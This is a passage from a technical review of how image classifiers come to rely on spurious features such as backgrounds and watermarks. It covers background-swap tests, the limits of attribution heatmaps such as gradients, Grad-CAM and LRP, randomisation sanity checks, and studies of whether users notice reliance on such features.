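Backgrounds can mislead large general-purpose models too, although the evidence is harder to interpret. Roder and Schweighofer tested three such models on Waterbirds without further training. CLIP, which matches images to text, had a worst-group accuracy of 31.5%. Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about images, reached 70.6% when instructed to ignore the background, but its accuracy was much lower without that instruction. CLIP classified only 60% of all the pictures correctly, however, so some of its errors may come from difficulty telling the two kinds of bird apart. On *Spawrious*, where the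 task is to recognise dog breeds in generated scenes, CLIP beat the specially trained models in most of the tests. Roder and Schweighofer attribute this partly to the number of dogs in such models' training data.

### What a swap identifies

Swapping the background is an experiment on the model. The tester chooses the background behind each animal, so the habitat, the photographer and an editor's preference for typical scenes don't influence the comparison. If the output changes, the edited pixels caused the change. No statistical test on ordinary photographs gives such direct evidence, since even the test that matches the causal graph can miss effects that cancel out.

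But the experiment is on the model and doesn't change the process that produced the labels. It tests only whether the model ignores the background, so the earlier classifiers that relied on a tumour's shadow or a fox's yellowish coat would both pass.

Pasting an animal onto a new background does not quite reproduce what would happen if the animal moved there, which is the change that counterfactual invariance concerns. A pasted cow is still lit as it was in the meadow and may have no hooves. The swap measures the effect of the background pixels, which can be smaller or larger than the effect of moving the animal.

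Even a sound model's output may change when the background changes, because the model may use the background as a suppressor to correct its measurement of the object.

### Where swaps go wrong

A cow pasted onto a new background may have a hard edge or a shadow that falls the wrong way, or it may float above the sea. A network that has never seen such pictures can change its answer because of these flaws alone. ImageNet-9 controls for this by also pasting objects onto backgrounds from other pictures of the same class. Suppose a classifier recognises 95% of cows in untouched photographs, 88% when they are pasted onto grass from another cow picture, and 70% when they are pasted onto sand. Editing lowers accuracy by seven points, and changing the background to sand lowers it by another eighteen. Comparing only the first and last figures would overstate the effect of the background by more than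 a third.

A mask can also cause the opposite error if it misses the edge of the animal, because a rim of cow then stays in the background and is copied with it into the next picture. Roder and Schweighofer had this problem when they used swapped pictures for training. Their method learns to find the object from a few hundred pictures with hand-marked patches, fills the hole that the object leaves, and pastes objects and backgrounds together in new combinations. The final classifier's accuracy dropped sharply when the masks marked only patches entirely inside the bird, but masks that included too much did little harm. How the hole was filled mattered less, and a good image generator beat filling with the picture's average colour by only about two points in the worst group.

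These findings concern training, but testers can also apply them by making the mask slightly too large. However, the larger mask carries a strip of the original background into the new image, and a sensitive classifier may respond to that strip.

Training on pasted pictures also makes the test harder to interpret, because a network could learn that the object is whatever has a cut-out edge around it. It would then do well on any test set made by pasting, such as Waterbirds. Roder and Schweighofer's method reached an impressive 92.2% in the worst group on Waterbirds without any exceptions in training, but it may have relied on these edges. Their results on *Spawrious* are more informative because a generator drew each scene as a whole. There the method still beat ERM in the worst group in five of the six tests, although in the hardest test it reached only 64.3%, compared with 51.3% for ERM.

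Some spurious features sit on the object and move with it. Suppose farm cows wear yellow ear tags and camels do not. A classifier that relies on the tag will give the same answer on grass, sand and snow. The chest tube is similar, since it lies across the lung the model is supposed to examine. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) criticises Waterbirds for testing only the background, when real photographs offer several shortcuts at once, and examines whether removing one makes a network rely more on the others. Its dataset UrbanCars therefore adds a second object that tends to appear with each kind of car.

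Researchers may not know in advance that a spurious feature exists. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) used an automatic tool to sort pictures of follicles by a known spurious feature. The tool's groups did not match that feature well and seemed to differ in follicle size instead. Choosing among models by their accuracy on these groups worked about as well as choosing at random.

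Other spurious features affect the whole image. Evening light changes the entire scene, and an X-ray machine leaves its characteristic contrast and grain throughout the picture. If one hospital's machine is associated with severe disease, replacing everything outside the lungs still leaves the machine's grain inside them. The output may barely change even if the model relies on that grain, and the tester may wrongly conclude that the model has learned to recognize the disease. The right test changes the property across the whole picture. In the chest X-ray experiment, a generator did this by showing each chest from the other view. Where practical and safe, it is simpler to photograph the same object twice with different equipment.

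### Ignoring the background and discarding it

A network can ignore the background in its answers and still record it internally. Most image classifiers compute a representation of the picture in many layers, and a last layer then takes a weighted sum of its features. Suppose the representation contains a shape score and a scene score, each +1 for "waterbird" or "water" and −1 for "landbird" or "land", and that the output is

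shape + 2 × scene

with "waterbird" as the answer when the sum is positive. A waterbird on land scores −1, so the network calls it a landbird. If someone changes the weight on the scene to zero, every answer follows the bird. No background swap will change the output any more, although the scene score is still in the representation.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, showed that something close to this works in real networks. They trained a network normally, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer on a small set with equal numbers from each group. They report 92.9% accuracy in the worst group of Waterbirds. In the rerun by Roder and Schweighofer, the same procedure reached 90.7%, compared with 74.9% for ERM and 82.2% for Group DRO, which trains the whole network to reduce the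 error in the worst group.

The ordinary network had therefore learned good features of the birds, and its failures came largely from the weights in the last layer. A network that passes a background-swap test after invariant training may have learned to detect the object, or it may only have changed how much weight it gives to features it already had.

The network also still represents the background, so later retraining can make use of it. When Roder and Schweighofer removed the mismatched pictures from the data, retraining the last layer gave a worst-group accuracy of 15.1%, compared with 33.4% for ERM. In such data the bird and the scene predict the label equally well, so training does not favor the bird over the scene. A hospital that retrains the last layer on its own patients could bring back a dependence that the developers had removed.

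A claim that a network keeps the background out of its representation, like the one *CouCE* makes for image retrieval, therefore needs a test of the representation. One option is to train a small classifier to predict the scene from the representation alone. This requires pictures in which scene and object are unrelated. In the Waterbirds training set, the classifier could name the scene correctly 95% of the time from a representation of only the bird. With equal numbers of pictures in all four groups, it would be right 50% of the time, and a clearly higher score would show that the representation still contains information about the scene. A score near 50% is weaker evidence that this information is absent, because a more flexible classifier might find what a simple one missed.

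Testers can also swap the background and measure how far the representation moves, compared with its distance from the representation of a different object in the same scene. For a retrieval network, this is the more important measurement, because the network finds similar pictures by comparing representations and has no last layer that could filter out the background.

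## Producing an attribution map, and what its values measure

Most attribution maps are easy to produce because they require only the network and one photograph, whereas a background swap also requires a mask and new scenes. What a map's values measure depends on the formula used to compute them. In the formulas below, f(x) is the network's score for one label, such as "cow", and xᵢ is one input value, such as the amount of red at one pixel.

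### Gradients

The input gradient is the slope of the score with respect to each input value:

gradientᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

The gradient of the model's score with respect to a pixel's red value measures how fast the score would change if that pixel became very slightly redder. It does not measure the effect of a large change, such as replacing grass with sand.

A second method multiplies the gradient by the input value, giving xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. In a linear model, this product is the amount that each input adds to the score. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes it as a reasonable starting point for networks too. But *Visualizing Uncertainty* (Jeong, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the score of a standard network (one built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero) equals the sum of these products plus a contribution from the network's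 constant terms, and the map leaves that contribution out.

For both methods, the user must choose which score to differentiate. A classifier usually computes one score per label and converts the scores into probabilities that depend only on the differences between them. Suppose the score for "cow" is outline + 5 × ground, and the score for "camel" is −outline + 5 × ground. The ground cancels out of the difference between them. But the gradient of the cow score is five times as large for the ground as for the outline, so the map highlights the background even though the model's probabilities don't depend on it. Jeong and colleagues point out that adding the same quantity to every score leaves the training loss unchanged, so the loss does not penalize the shared ground term. A user can avoid the problem by differentiating the gap between the two scores, which is 2 × outline.

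### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients compare the photograph x with a baseline picture x′, which is often completely black:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

In practice, a program creates a series of pictures that fade from the baseline to the photograph, averages the gradient over them, and multiplies the average by the difference between the photograph and the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 pictures usually bring the result within 5% of the exact value. Each value measures how much one input contributes to the change in score along this fade, and the values add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

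Suppose a score equals the amount of green, x, until x reaches 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so both gradient maps give the green a value of zero. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 give it a value of 1, which is the whole change in score. With a baseline of 1.5 they give it zero, because the score is already 1 at the baseline.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and contains no signal, such as a black image or random noise. With a black baseline, every black pixel in the input gets a value of zero, regardless of how the model uses it.

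They also prove that, among methods that add up gradients along a single path, only the straight fade always gives equal values to inputs with identical roles. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that such proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance. SHAP, another popular method, adds the features one at a time and averages each feature's effect over all possible orders. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of an outline score of 1 and a ground score of 3. With a baseline of zero for both, integrated gradients give all the credit to the outline, while SHAP gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between them somewhat subjective. Integrated gradients give the ground a value of zero even though removing it would reduce the output from 1 to 0, so a zero doesn't show that the model ignores the background.

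### Occlusion

Occlusion covers one region R of the picture at a time and records the change:

occlusion(R) = f(x) − f(x with R covered)

*Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) uses occlusion, dividing the image into a 15 × 15 grid and setting each cell to zero in turn, which takes 225 extra runs of the network. Unlike a gradient, occlusion measures the effect of an actual change to the image, so it resembles a series of small background swaps.

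The user chooses the size of the patch and what to fill it with. Small patches can miss a feature that occurs in several places. If a network outputs "cow" whenever an image contains grass, covering one cell leaves grass visible elsewhere, so the score does not change. The map is then blank even though the network uses only grass. The choice of fill matters for the same reason as the choice of replacement in a background swap.

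### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM uses the network's internal features instead of the pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, describe the following steps:

1. Choose a convolutional layer, usually the last. Its output is a set of small grids Aᵏ, each showing where one learned feature appears in the picture.
2. Average the gradient of the label's score over the Z cells of each grid: αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂f/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.
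3. Add up the grids with these weights and replace negative totals with zero: map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ).
4. Enlarge the result to the size of the photograph.

The values estimate the locations of features that raise the score. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, the last layer's grid has 14 × 14 cells, so in a photograph 224 pixels wide each cell covers a square of 16 × 16 pixels. A cell also responds to parts of the picture well outside its square, so a high value on a cow's leg can come partly from the grass beside it. An earlier layer can give a finer grid, but its map distinguishes less well between labels.

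Step 3 can hide the background. Suppose a layer has one grid for cow heads and one for sand, and the cow score is the average of the first minus twice the average of the second. In a photograph of a cow on grass, the sand grid is empty, so the map highlights only the head. In a photograph of a cow on sand, the sand cells have negative totals. Step 3 sets these to zero, so the map again highlights only the head, even though the sand lowers the cow score and may change the answer. Selvaraju and colleagues also describe a version that reverses the sign of the gradients to show evidence against a label. It would highlight the sand in the second photograph and nothing in the first.

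"Grad-CAM: Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Gradient-based Localization" used occlusion maps as a reference to check Grad-CAM. Over 2,510 images, the average rank correlation between the two kinds of map was 0.254, where 1 means that they order the regions identically and 0 means no relationship. Three earlier methods scored lower, but 0.254 is still weak agreement, so a Grad-CAM map is not a reliable record of how the model's output changes when each region is covered.

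### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score backwards through the network, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed into it. The values measure shares of the score under the division rule the user chooses. An example from Sundararajan and colleagues shows that two networks can compute exactly the same function but receive different LRP maps. Deep Taylor decomposition, a related method, also needs reference points. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) cites work showing that the choice of these points can lead to almost any explanation.

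### From values to a highlighted area

Whoever makes a heatmap has to decide how to handle negative values. In one example from Sundararajan and colleagues, a network grades eye disease from photographs of the retina, and the integrated gradients are positive around the edges of the lesions and negative inside them. A map of only the positive values would show rings, while a map of absolute values would also fill in the centres.

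Whether a cell passes a threshold can also depend on the strongest cell in the map. To draw a box around an object, Selvaraju and colleagues keep every part of the map above 15% of its maximum. If the maximum is 1, the threshold is 0.15. If the strongest cell alone rose to 10, the threshold would become 1.5 and every other cell would be removed, even though its value had not changed.

Viviano and colleagues instead keep as many of the highest-scoring pixels as the human-drawn mask contains, then compute the mask overlap:

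IoU = area shared by both / area covered by either

If the mask and the highlighted region have 100 pixels each and share 60, the overlap is 60/140, or 43%. But suppose 100 object pixels have a value of 1 and 900 background pixels have a value of 0.5. The overlap is 100%, even though the background values add up to 450 and the object values to 100.

### Two classifiers and a coloured digit

A map can also have the right location and still reveal nothing about which property of the object the model uses. Suppose a digit covers 100 pixels of a black picture and is either pure red or pure green. Each pixel has a red value R and a green value G between 0 and 1. Two linear classifiers compute these scores by adding over all pixels:

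colour score = Σ (R − G)
shape score = Σ w(R + G)

The weight w is 1 or −1, depending on the pixel's position. For a red digit, gradient times input gives each digit pixel a red value of 1 in the colour classifier and 1 or −1 in the shape classifier. The green values are zero. Taking absolute values and summing over the channels produces identical maps, with 1 on the digit and 0 elsewhere, that exactly match a mask of the digit.

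Repainting the digit green changes the colour score from 100 to −100 and leaves the shape score unchanged. With more varied weights, the shape map would be brighter on some strokes than on others, but it would still be zero off the digit. The maps are accurate, since both classifiers get their whole score from the digit's pixels, which carry both colour and shape. The same is true in Coloured MNIST, so a heatmap concentrated on the digit is no evidence that invariant training removed the use of colour.

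Even the location depends on the user's choices. For a linear classifier, integrated gradients equal the weight times the difference from the baseline. With absolute values summed over the channels, the colour classifier's map of a red digit is:

| Baseline | Each digit pixel | Each background pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1 | 0 |
| Mid-grey | 1 | 1 |
| White | 1 | 2 |

With a white baseline, the background gets higher values than the digit. At a black pixel, the red channel contributes −1 and the green channel contributes +1. These cancel in the score, but their absolute values sum to 2. All three baselines have a colour score of zero, so the advice to pick a baseline with a score near zero does not help choose between them. Summing the signed contributions would give 1 on the digit and 0 elsewhere with all three baselines. Taking absolute values is common, however, and *Feature salience*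 (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) also reports that maps of trained networks depend on whether high or low input values represent bright pixels.

### A background that is unrelated to the label

The opposite error occurs with suppressors. Suppose a classifier has to tell a pale species from a dark one. Let Y be 1 for the pale species and −1 for the dark one, and let D be 1 in bright light and −1 in dim light. The light is independent of the species, and all four combinations are equally common. The brightness of the animal, X₁, depends on both, while the brightness of the background, X₂, depends only on the light:

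X₁ = Y + D
X₂ = D
X₁ − X₂ = Y

The animal's brightness alone gives the right answer 75% of the time, because a pale animal in dim light looks the same as a dark animal in bright light. The background alone is no better than a coin toss. Subtracting one from the other gives a perfect classifier, whose gradient is 1 for the animal and −1 for the background. In absolute value, the two regions are equally important. With gradient times input, the background can even get all the credit:

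| Picture | X₁ | X₂ | Value for the animal | Value for the background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pale, bright light | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Pale, dim light | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dark, bright light | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Dark, dim light | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |

If the background varied only half as much with the light, the classifier would need to give it twice the weight of the animal.

This classifier uses no spurious correlation, because the background is unrelated to the species. Its accuracy also stays perfect however often the light is bright, so it satisfies IRM's requirement in any set of environments where the light affects both regions in this way. Training for invariance would not penalize it, and its heatmap would keep highlighting the background. The classifier could still fail in a new place. If a camera's flash lit the animal but not the scene behind it, subtracting the background would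 no longer remove the effect of the light.

Wilming and colleagues analysed a more general version of this problem and showed that gradients, integrated gradients, SHAP and several other methods give a suppressor a nonzero value. The few methods that give it exactly zero all use the data as well as the model. One of them takes the covariance between each feature and the model's output, which in the example above is 1 for the animal and 0 for the background. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found in simulations that LRP also failed to rule out suppressors, but notes that the effect of suppressors on explanations in practice is hard to estimate.

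Whether this counts as an error depends on what the user wants to know. Wilming and colleagues tentatively define a feature as important only if it is associated with the label, and by that definition the gradient is wrong. But if someone pastes the dark animal from a bright scene onto a dim one, the classifier's output changes from −1 to 1. So for a user who wants to know whether the background affects the model, the gradient is right and the covariance is wrong. The covariance can also highlight grass for a classifier that uses only the outline, because cows tend to appear with grass.

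Telling a suppressor from a spurious feature requires checking whether the background is associated with the label in the data. The attribution map doesn't contain this information. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) concludes that methods that assign importance to suppressors cannot be used to answer questions about confounding.

### The impossibility theorems

So a map may highlight the object when the model uses a spurious feature, or the background when the model uses no spurious correlation. Both examples involved linear models, for which the formulas at least recover the weights. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for more flexible models, some maps cannot reliably show even whether a feature affects the output near a given input.

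Their main theorem covers attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its values add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. They call a method linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the value that its own function would get alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. Gradients, occlusion and Grad-CAM are not complete in general, so the theorem does not apply to them, but that is not evidence that they are reliable.

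A single feature is enough to see the problem. Let x be the amount of green, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 2:

| Score | Attribution at x = 2 | Effect of a small change in x |
|---|---|---|
| x up to 1, then constant | 1 | None |
| x/2 | 1 | Half the change in x |
| Distance between x and 1 | 0 | Equal to the change in x |

With one feature, completeness forces the attribution to equal the score at 2 minus the score at 0, whatever the model does close to 2. The first two models have the same attribution, but only the second is sensitive to small changes. The third is the most sensitive and has an attribution of zero. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that any attribution is compatible with any local behaviour if the class of models includes simple piecewise linear functions and the baseline extends beyond the range of changes in question. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough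 for this result to apply, but linear models are not.

They use "random guessing" to mean deciding whether the model depends on the feature without looking at the attribution. Sensitivity is the probability of detecting a dependence that exists, and specificity is the probability of correctly finding none when none exists. Someone who ignores the map and declares a dependence 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 30%, and any such guesser's figures add up to 100%. According to the theorem, no rule based on these attributions can guarantee a higher total across all the models in the class.

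This is a worst-case result, so a rule could still work well for the networks that training usually produces, but a user who relies on that needs a further assumption about those networks. The result does not mean that the values are random or that half of all conclusions from them are wrong.

Bilodeau and colleagues offer some evidence that the problem extends beyond rare cases. In a simple family of one-feature models with a randomly drawn coefficient, the attribution's sign disagreed with the model's slope between a quarter and a half of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, including three image collections. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost all tests. Plain gradients and LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs near one input, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing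 on images. The image tests concerned small changes to single pixels, so they do not show how well people can judge the influence of a whole background from a heatmap.

### Reliable tests that remain possible

The theorems leave room for more direct methods. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient correctly detects sensitivity to sufficiently small changes. For larger ones, a tester can change the feature and run the model again. If the output can change by at most L times the change in a feature, then n random trials over a range of δ detect an effect of size ε with a probability of at least

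1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, a range of 5% and an effect of 1%, five trials detect the effect 92% of the time, with no false positives. Testing ten pixels together takes about 20,000 trials to reach a detection rate above 90%. The number of trials grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so nobody could test every combination of values in a background of thousands of pixels. A background swap is manageable because it tests only a selection of scenes, but it can miss an effect that appears in other scenes.

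Maps can still suggest what to test. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses. Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hair, so they suspected that the network was using gender. They counted the training pictures and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added male nurses and female doctors, kept the number of pictures per label the same, and retrained the network. It reached 90% accuracy on a more balanced test set, whereas the original had reached 82% in its test. The original network's map already highlighted the person, so checking its overlap with a mask of the person would not have raised suspicion.

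## Checking whether the map depends on what the model learned

The best-known success of attribution maps comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep network and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique. Both recognised horses accurately. But for one horse picture, the deep network's LRP map highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted a line of text in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such text, which nobody had noticed. The pictures came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, where horse photographs often carried a copyright watermark (*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, 2019).

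The map alone does not show that the classifier used the tag, because bright lettering with sharp edges might get high values in any classifier's map. Lapuschkin and colleagues got that evidence by editing the pictures. When they cut the tag out of horse pictures, the Fisher vector classifier's score for "horse" dropped clearly, while the deep network's score hardly moved. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

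The deep network is a partial control for the map, since it did not use the tag and its map did not highlight the tag. But the two classifiers also differ in many other ways, including how LRP passes scores back through them. A better control would be a second classifier of the same kind as the one that used the tag, trained in the same way but on pictures where the tag is equally common in every class. If its map also highlights the tag, the highlighting is not evidence that the original classifier relies on the tag.

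Lapuschkin and colleagues also wrote a program that sorts the maps for a class into groups with similar patterns. With it, they found that the deep network was using a spurious feature for aeroplanes, the strips added at the edges of a photograph to make it square. Changing how they filled these strips strongly affected the output. People had already looked through maps for all 20 classes without noticing this. The strips were mostly plain blue, so sharp edges are unlikely to explain why the maps highlighted them.

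### Maps of networks that have learned nothing

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed an extreme form of control, in which the second network has learned nothing useful. They used two versions:

- Weight randomisation: replace the trained weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working down to the input, and compare the maps before and after.
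- Label randomisation: shuffle the training labels, train a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them, and compare its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

If a method produces the same map for a trained network and for one with random weights, the map cannot depend on what the network learned. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed this test because their maps changed. Guided Backprop, which computes a gradient but discards negative values as it passes back through the network, failed because its maps stayed the same even after every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backprop map, failed for the same reason.

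For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on whether the map showed signed or absolute values. The signs changed almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, and the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero. In absolute value, the maps still looked much like the originals, and the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. Both methods normally give black pixels a value of zero, so their maps of MNIST digits are blank outside the digit, whatever the network's weights. An analyst could therefore mistake the map of a network trained on shuffled labels for a sensible explanation.

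Adebayo and colleagues also found that some maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple formula that marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no model. They trace this partly to the structure of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter everywhere in a picture. Suppose a filter takes twice the brightness of one pixel, subtracts the brightness of the next, and replaces negative results with zero. The score adds up the results along a row of pixels that starts with brightness 1 and then jumps to 3:

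| Pixel | Filter result at this pixel | Gradient of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the dark part | 2 × 1 − 1 = 1 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Last dark pixel | 2 × 1 − 3 = −1, replaced by 0 | −1 |
| First bright pixel | 2 × 3 − 3 = 3 | 2 |
| Inside the bright part | 2 × 3 − 3 = 3 | 2 − 1 = 1 |

The gradient stands out only at the edge, although nobody trained this filter. In a photograph of a cow against a smooth field, the same effect could highlight the cow's outline even if the network has never learned to recognize cows.

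### The dispute over the randomisation test

Researchers have since questioned both passes and failures in this test. Passing is easy for a map that contains nothing but noise. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, examined the structural similarity index (SSIM), a common way of comparing maps. It is 1 for identical maps, and part of it is the fraction

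(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and C is 0.01, two maps with a covariance of 0.5 score about 0.5, while two unrelated maps of random noise score about 0.005. The test rewards low similarity, so a method that ignores the network and prints fresh noise each time gets an excellent result. Binder and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why gradients do well, since gradient maps of deep networks are noisy.

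A method can also fail the randomisation test even though its maps are correct. If the early layers of a network do not respond to the surface of a lake, no change to the later layers can make the lake affect the output, and a correct map should leave it dark before and after the change. Some networks also contain connections that carry a signal past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers in such a network, its scores for 1,000 classes remained correlated with the original scores, so its maps should have stayed partly the same. They also tested methods by blurring the highlighted regions and recording the change in output. Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP did clearly better than the gradient methods on this test, although they had done poorly on the randomisation test.

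This defence works for networks whose early layers are still intact. It is weaker at the end of the procedure, when every weight is random and the Guided Backprop map still looks the same.

The result of the test also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test with pictures that contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the shape. Plain gradients and Guided Backprop both passed, and highlighted the object that determined the label. This is good evidence for maps in an easy case, where the two candidate features are in separate places and the network has no reason to use the wrong one. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) adds that results can depend on how the random weights are drawn.

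Researchers still use the test to support new methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its maps changed considerably after randomisation, and says this suggests that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". That conclusion is too strong, because the change shows only that the maps depend on the weights in some way. A map could depend on the weights and still highlight the grass for a network that uses only the cow. Testing whether maps reveal reliance on a particular feature requires trained networks that differ in whether they use it.

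### Networks made to rely on a tag, a stripe or a blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, built such networks to estimate a child's age group from a hand X-ray, grade arthritis in knee X-rays and recognise ten breeds of dog. For each task, they added a spurious feature to the training pictures of one class, either a small hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background.

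Before looking at any maps, the researchers checked whether the networks used the feature. They took pictures that lacked the feature and that the network did not assign to the class tied to it, then added the feature. The spurious score is the share of these pictures that switched to that class. Suppose a network assigns 1,000 untagged hand X-rays to age groups other than the one tied to the tag. If adding the tag moves 900 of them into that group, the score is 0.9. The researchers called a network spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the features, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three features and every class. The score measures the effect shown in the Ferrari experiment and, like a background swap, requires no map.

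They then compared maps from the two kinds of network using SSIM:

- Detection: how closely the spurious network's map of a picture with the feature matches an ideal map that highlights only the feature. Higher is better.
- Cause for concern: how similar the two networks' maps are for a picture without the feature. A high value means that the map gives no warning to someone who has only ordinary pictures.
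- False alarm: how similar the two networks' maps are for a picture with the feature. A high value means that a map could suggest reliance where there is none.
- False alarm against the ideal: how closely the normal network's map of a picture with the feature matches the ideal map. Lower is better.

The table gives the results for the tag. The ranges cover plain gradients, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of a picture. The values for Guided Backprop are in brackets.

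| Measure | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.65–0.67 (0.81) | 0.47–0.51 (0.76) | 0.71–0.79 (0.88) |
| Cause for concern | 0.35–0.39 (0.75) | 0.32–0.35 (0.66) | 0.39–0.42 (0.64) |
| False alarm | 0.51–0.55 (0.68) | 0.45–0.47 (0.69) | 0.59–0.68 (0.73) |
| False alarm against the ideal | 0.46–0.56 (0.61) | 0.41–0.48 (0.63) | 0.73–0.77 (0.81) |

The maps usually highlighted a tag that the network used (first row), but they also highlighted a tag that the network did not use (last row). For dogs, the plain gradient map matched the ideal better for the normal network (0.76) than for the spurious network (0.71). Anyone who saw only the normal network's map would have had good reason to suspect, wrongly, that the network used the tag.

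Blur was harder to detect, with detection values between 0.13 and 0.35. But another table in the paper's appendix gives values from 0.49 to 0.92 for what seems to be the same comparison on hand X-rays, so it is unclear how much harder blur was to detect. Some difficulty is expected because a blurred background leaves few edges for a map to highlight.

### What the cause-for-concern values lack

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the second row that maps give a user no warning of a feature that is absent from the pictures, but the SSIM scores are not enough to establish this. By the paper's rule of thumb, an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity. So for three of the four methods, the spurious network's maps of ordinary pictures looked quite different from the normal network's, which on its face should count as a warning.

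Whether a score of about 0.4 means the maps fail to reveal reliance on the tag depends on how much the maps of two normal networks differ, since networks that start from different random weights will not produce identical maps. If two normal networks also score about 0.4, reliance on the tag had no visible effect on the maps of ordinary pictures. If they score 0.8, it changed the maps considerably, and someone familiar with normal maps might have noticed. The researchers trained five networks of each kind but do not report this comparison. They give only the SSIM of unrelated pictures, which is below 0.005. It is easier to accept that Guided Backprop fails to reveal the reliance, since its scores of 0.64 to 0.75 indicate fairly similar maps.

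Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, found a further problem with these measures. They made artificial heatmaps for a task with simple drawn shapes. One set was ideal, highlighting a stripe only for networks that used it, and another was pure noise. The cause-for-concern value was about 0.99 for both, and noise scored 0.965 even on the detection measure. Such high values and the finding that noise has an SSIM near zero can both occur, because SSIM is close to 1 even for unrelated maps if their values vary very little compared with the constant C. SSIM values from different studies are therefore hard to compare without a baseline from each.

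Cardozo and colleagues proposed a different measure, which is how well a separate classifier can identify from a single map whether the network that produced it used a spurious feature. For each feature, they trained 100 networks that used it and 100 that did not, then trained the classifier on maps from 70 networks of each kind. Guessing would be right half the time. With heatmaps, the classifier was right for 80% of maps when the feature was a small square, 83% when it was a stripe and 72% when it was noise over the whole picture. Even on pictures without the feature, it was right for 84%, 90% and 86% of maps, provided the pictures came from the class tied to the feature.

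So the maps contained information about reliance, often in a form that people could not see. But to train this classifier, the researchers had to know the feature in advance and build 200 networks around it, which a user who does not know what to look for cannot do.

### What people concluded from the maps

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to judge dog-breed classifiers. The researchers told only some participants about possible spurious features. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). One group saw SmoothGrad maps, a second saw only the classifier's predictions, and a third saw the training pictures that had most influenced a prediction. A fourth saw results from TCAV, which measures how strongly a score depends on a concept, such as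 a tag, that the user defines with example pictures.

| Median rating | Normal, not told | Normal, told | Spurious, not told | Spurious, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The SmoothGrad maps helped somewhat. On a five-point scale, participants who saw them gave the spurious classifier a median rating of 3, compared with 4 from those who saw only predictions. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and telling participants about possible spurious features did not lower the rating. Only those who knew about these features and saw TCAV results rejected the classifier. Medians on this scale are too coarse to show small effects.

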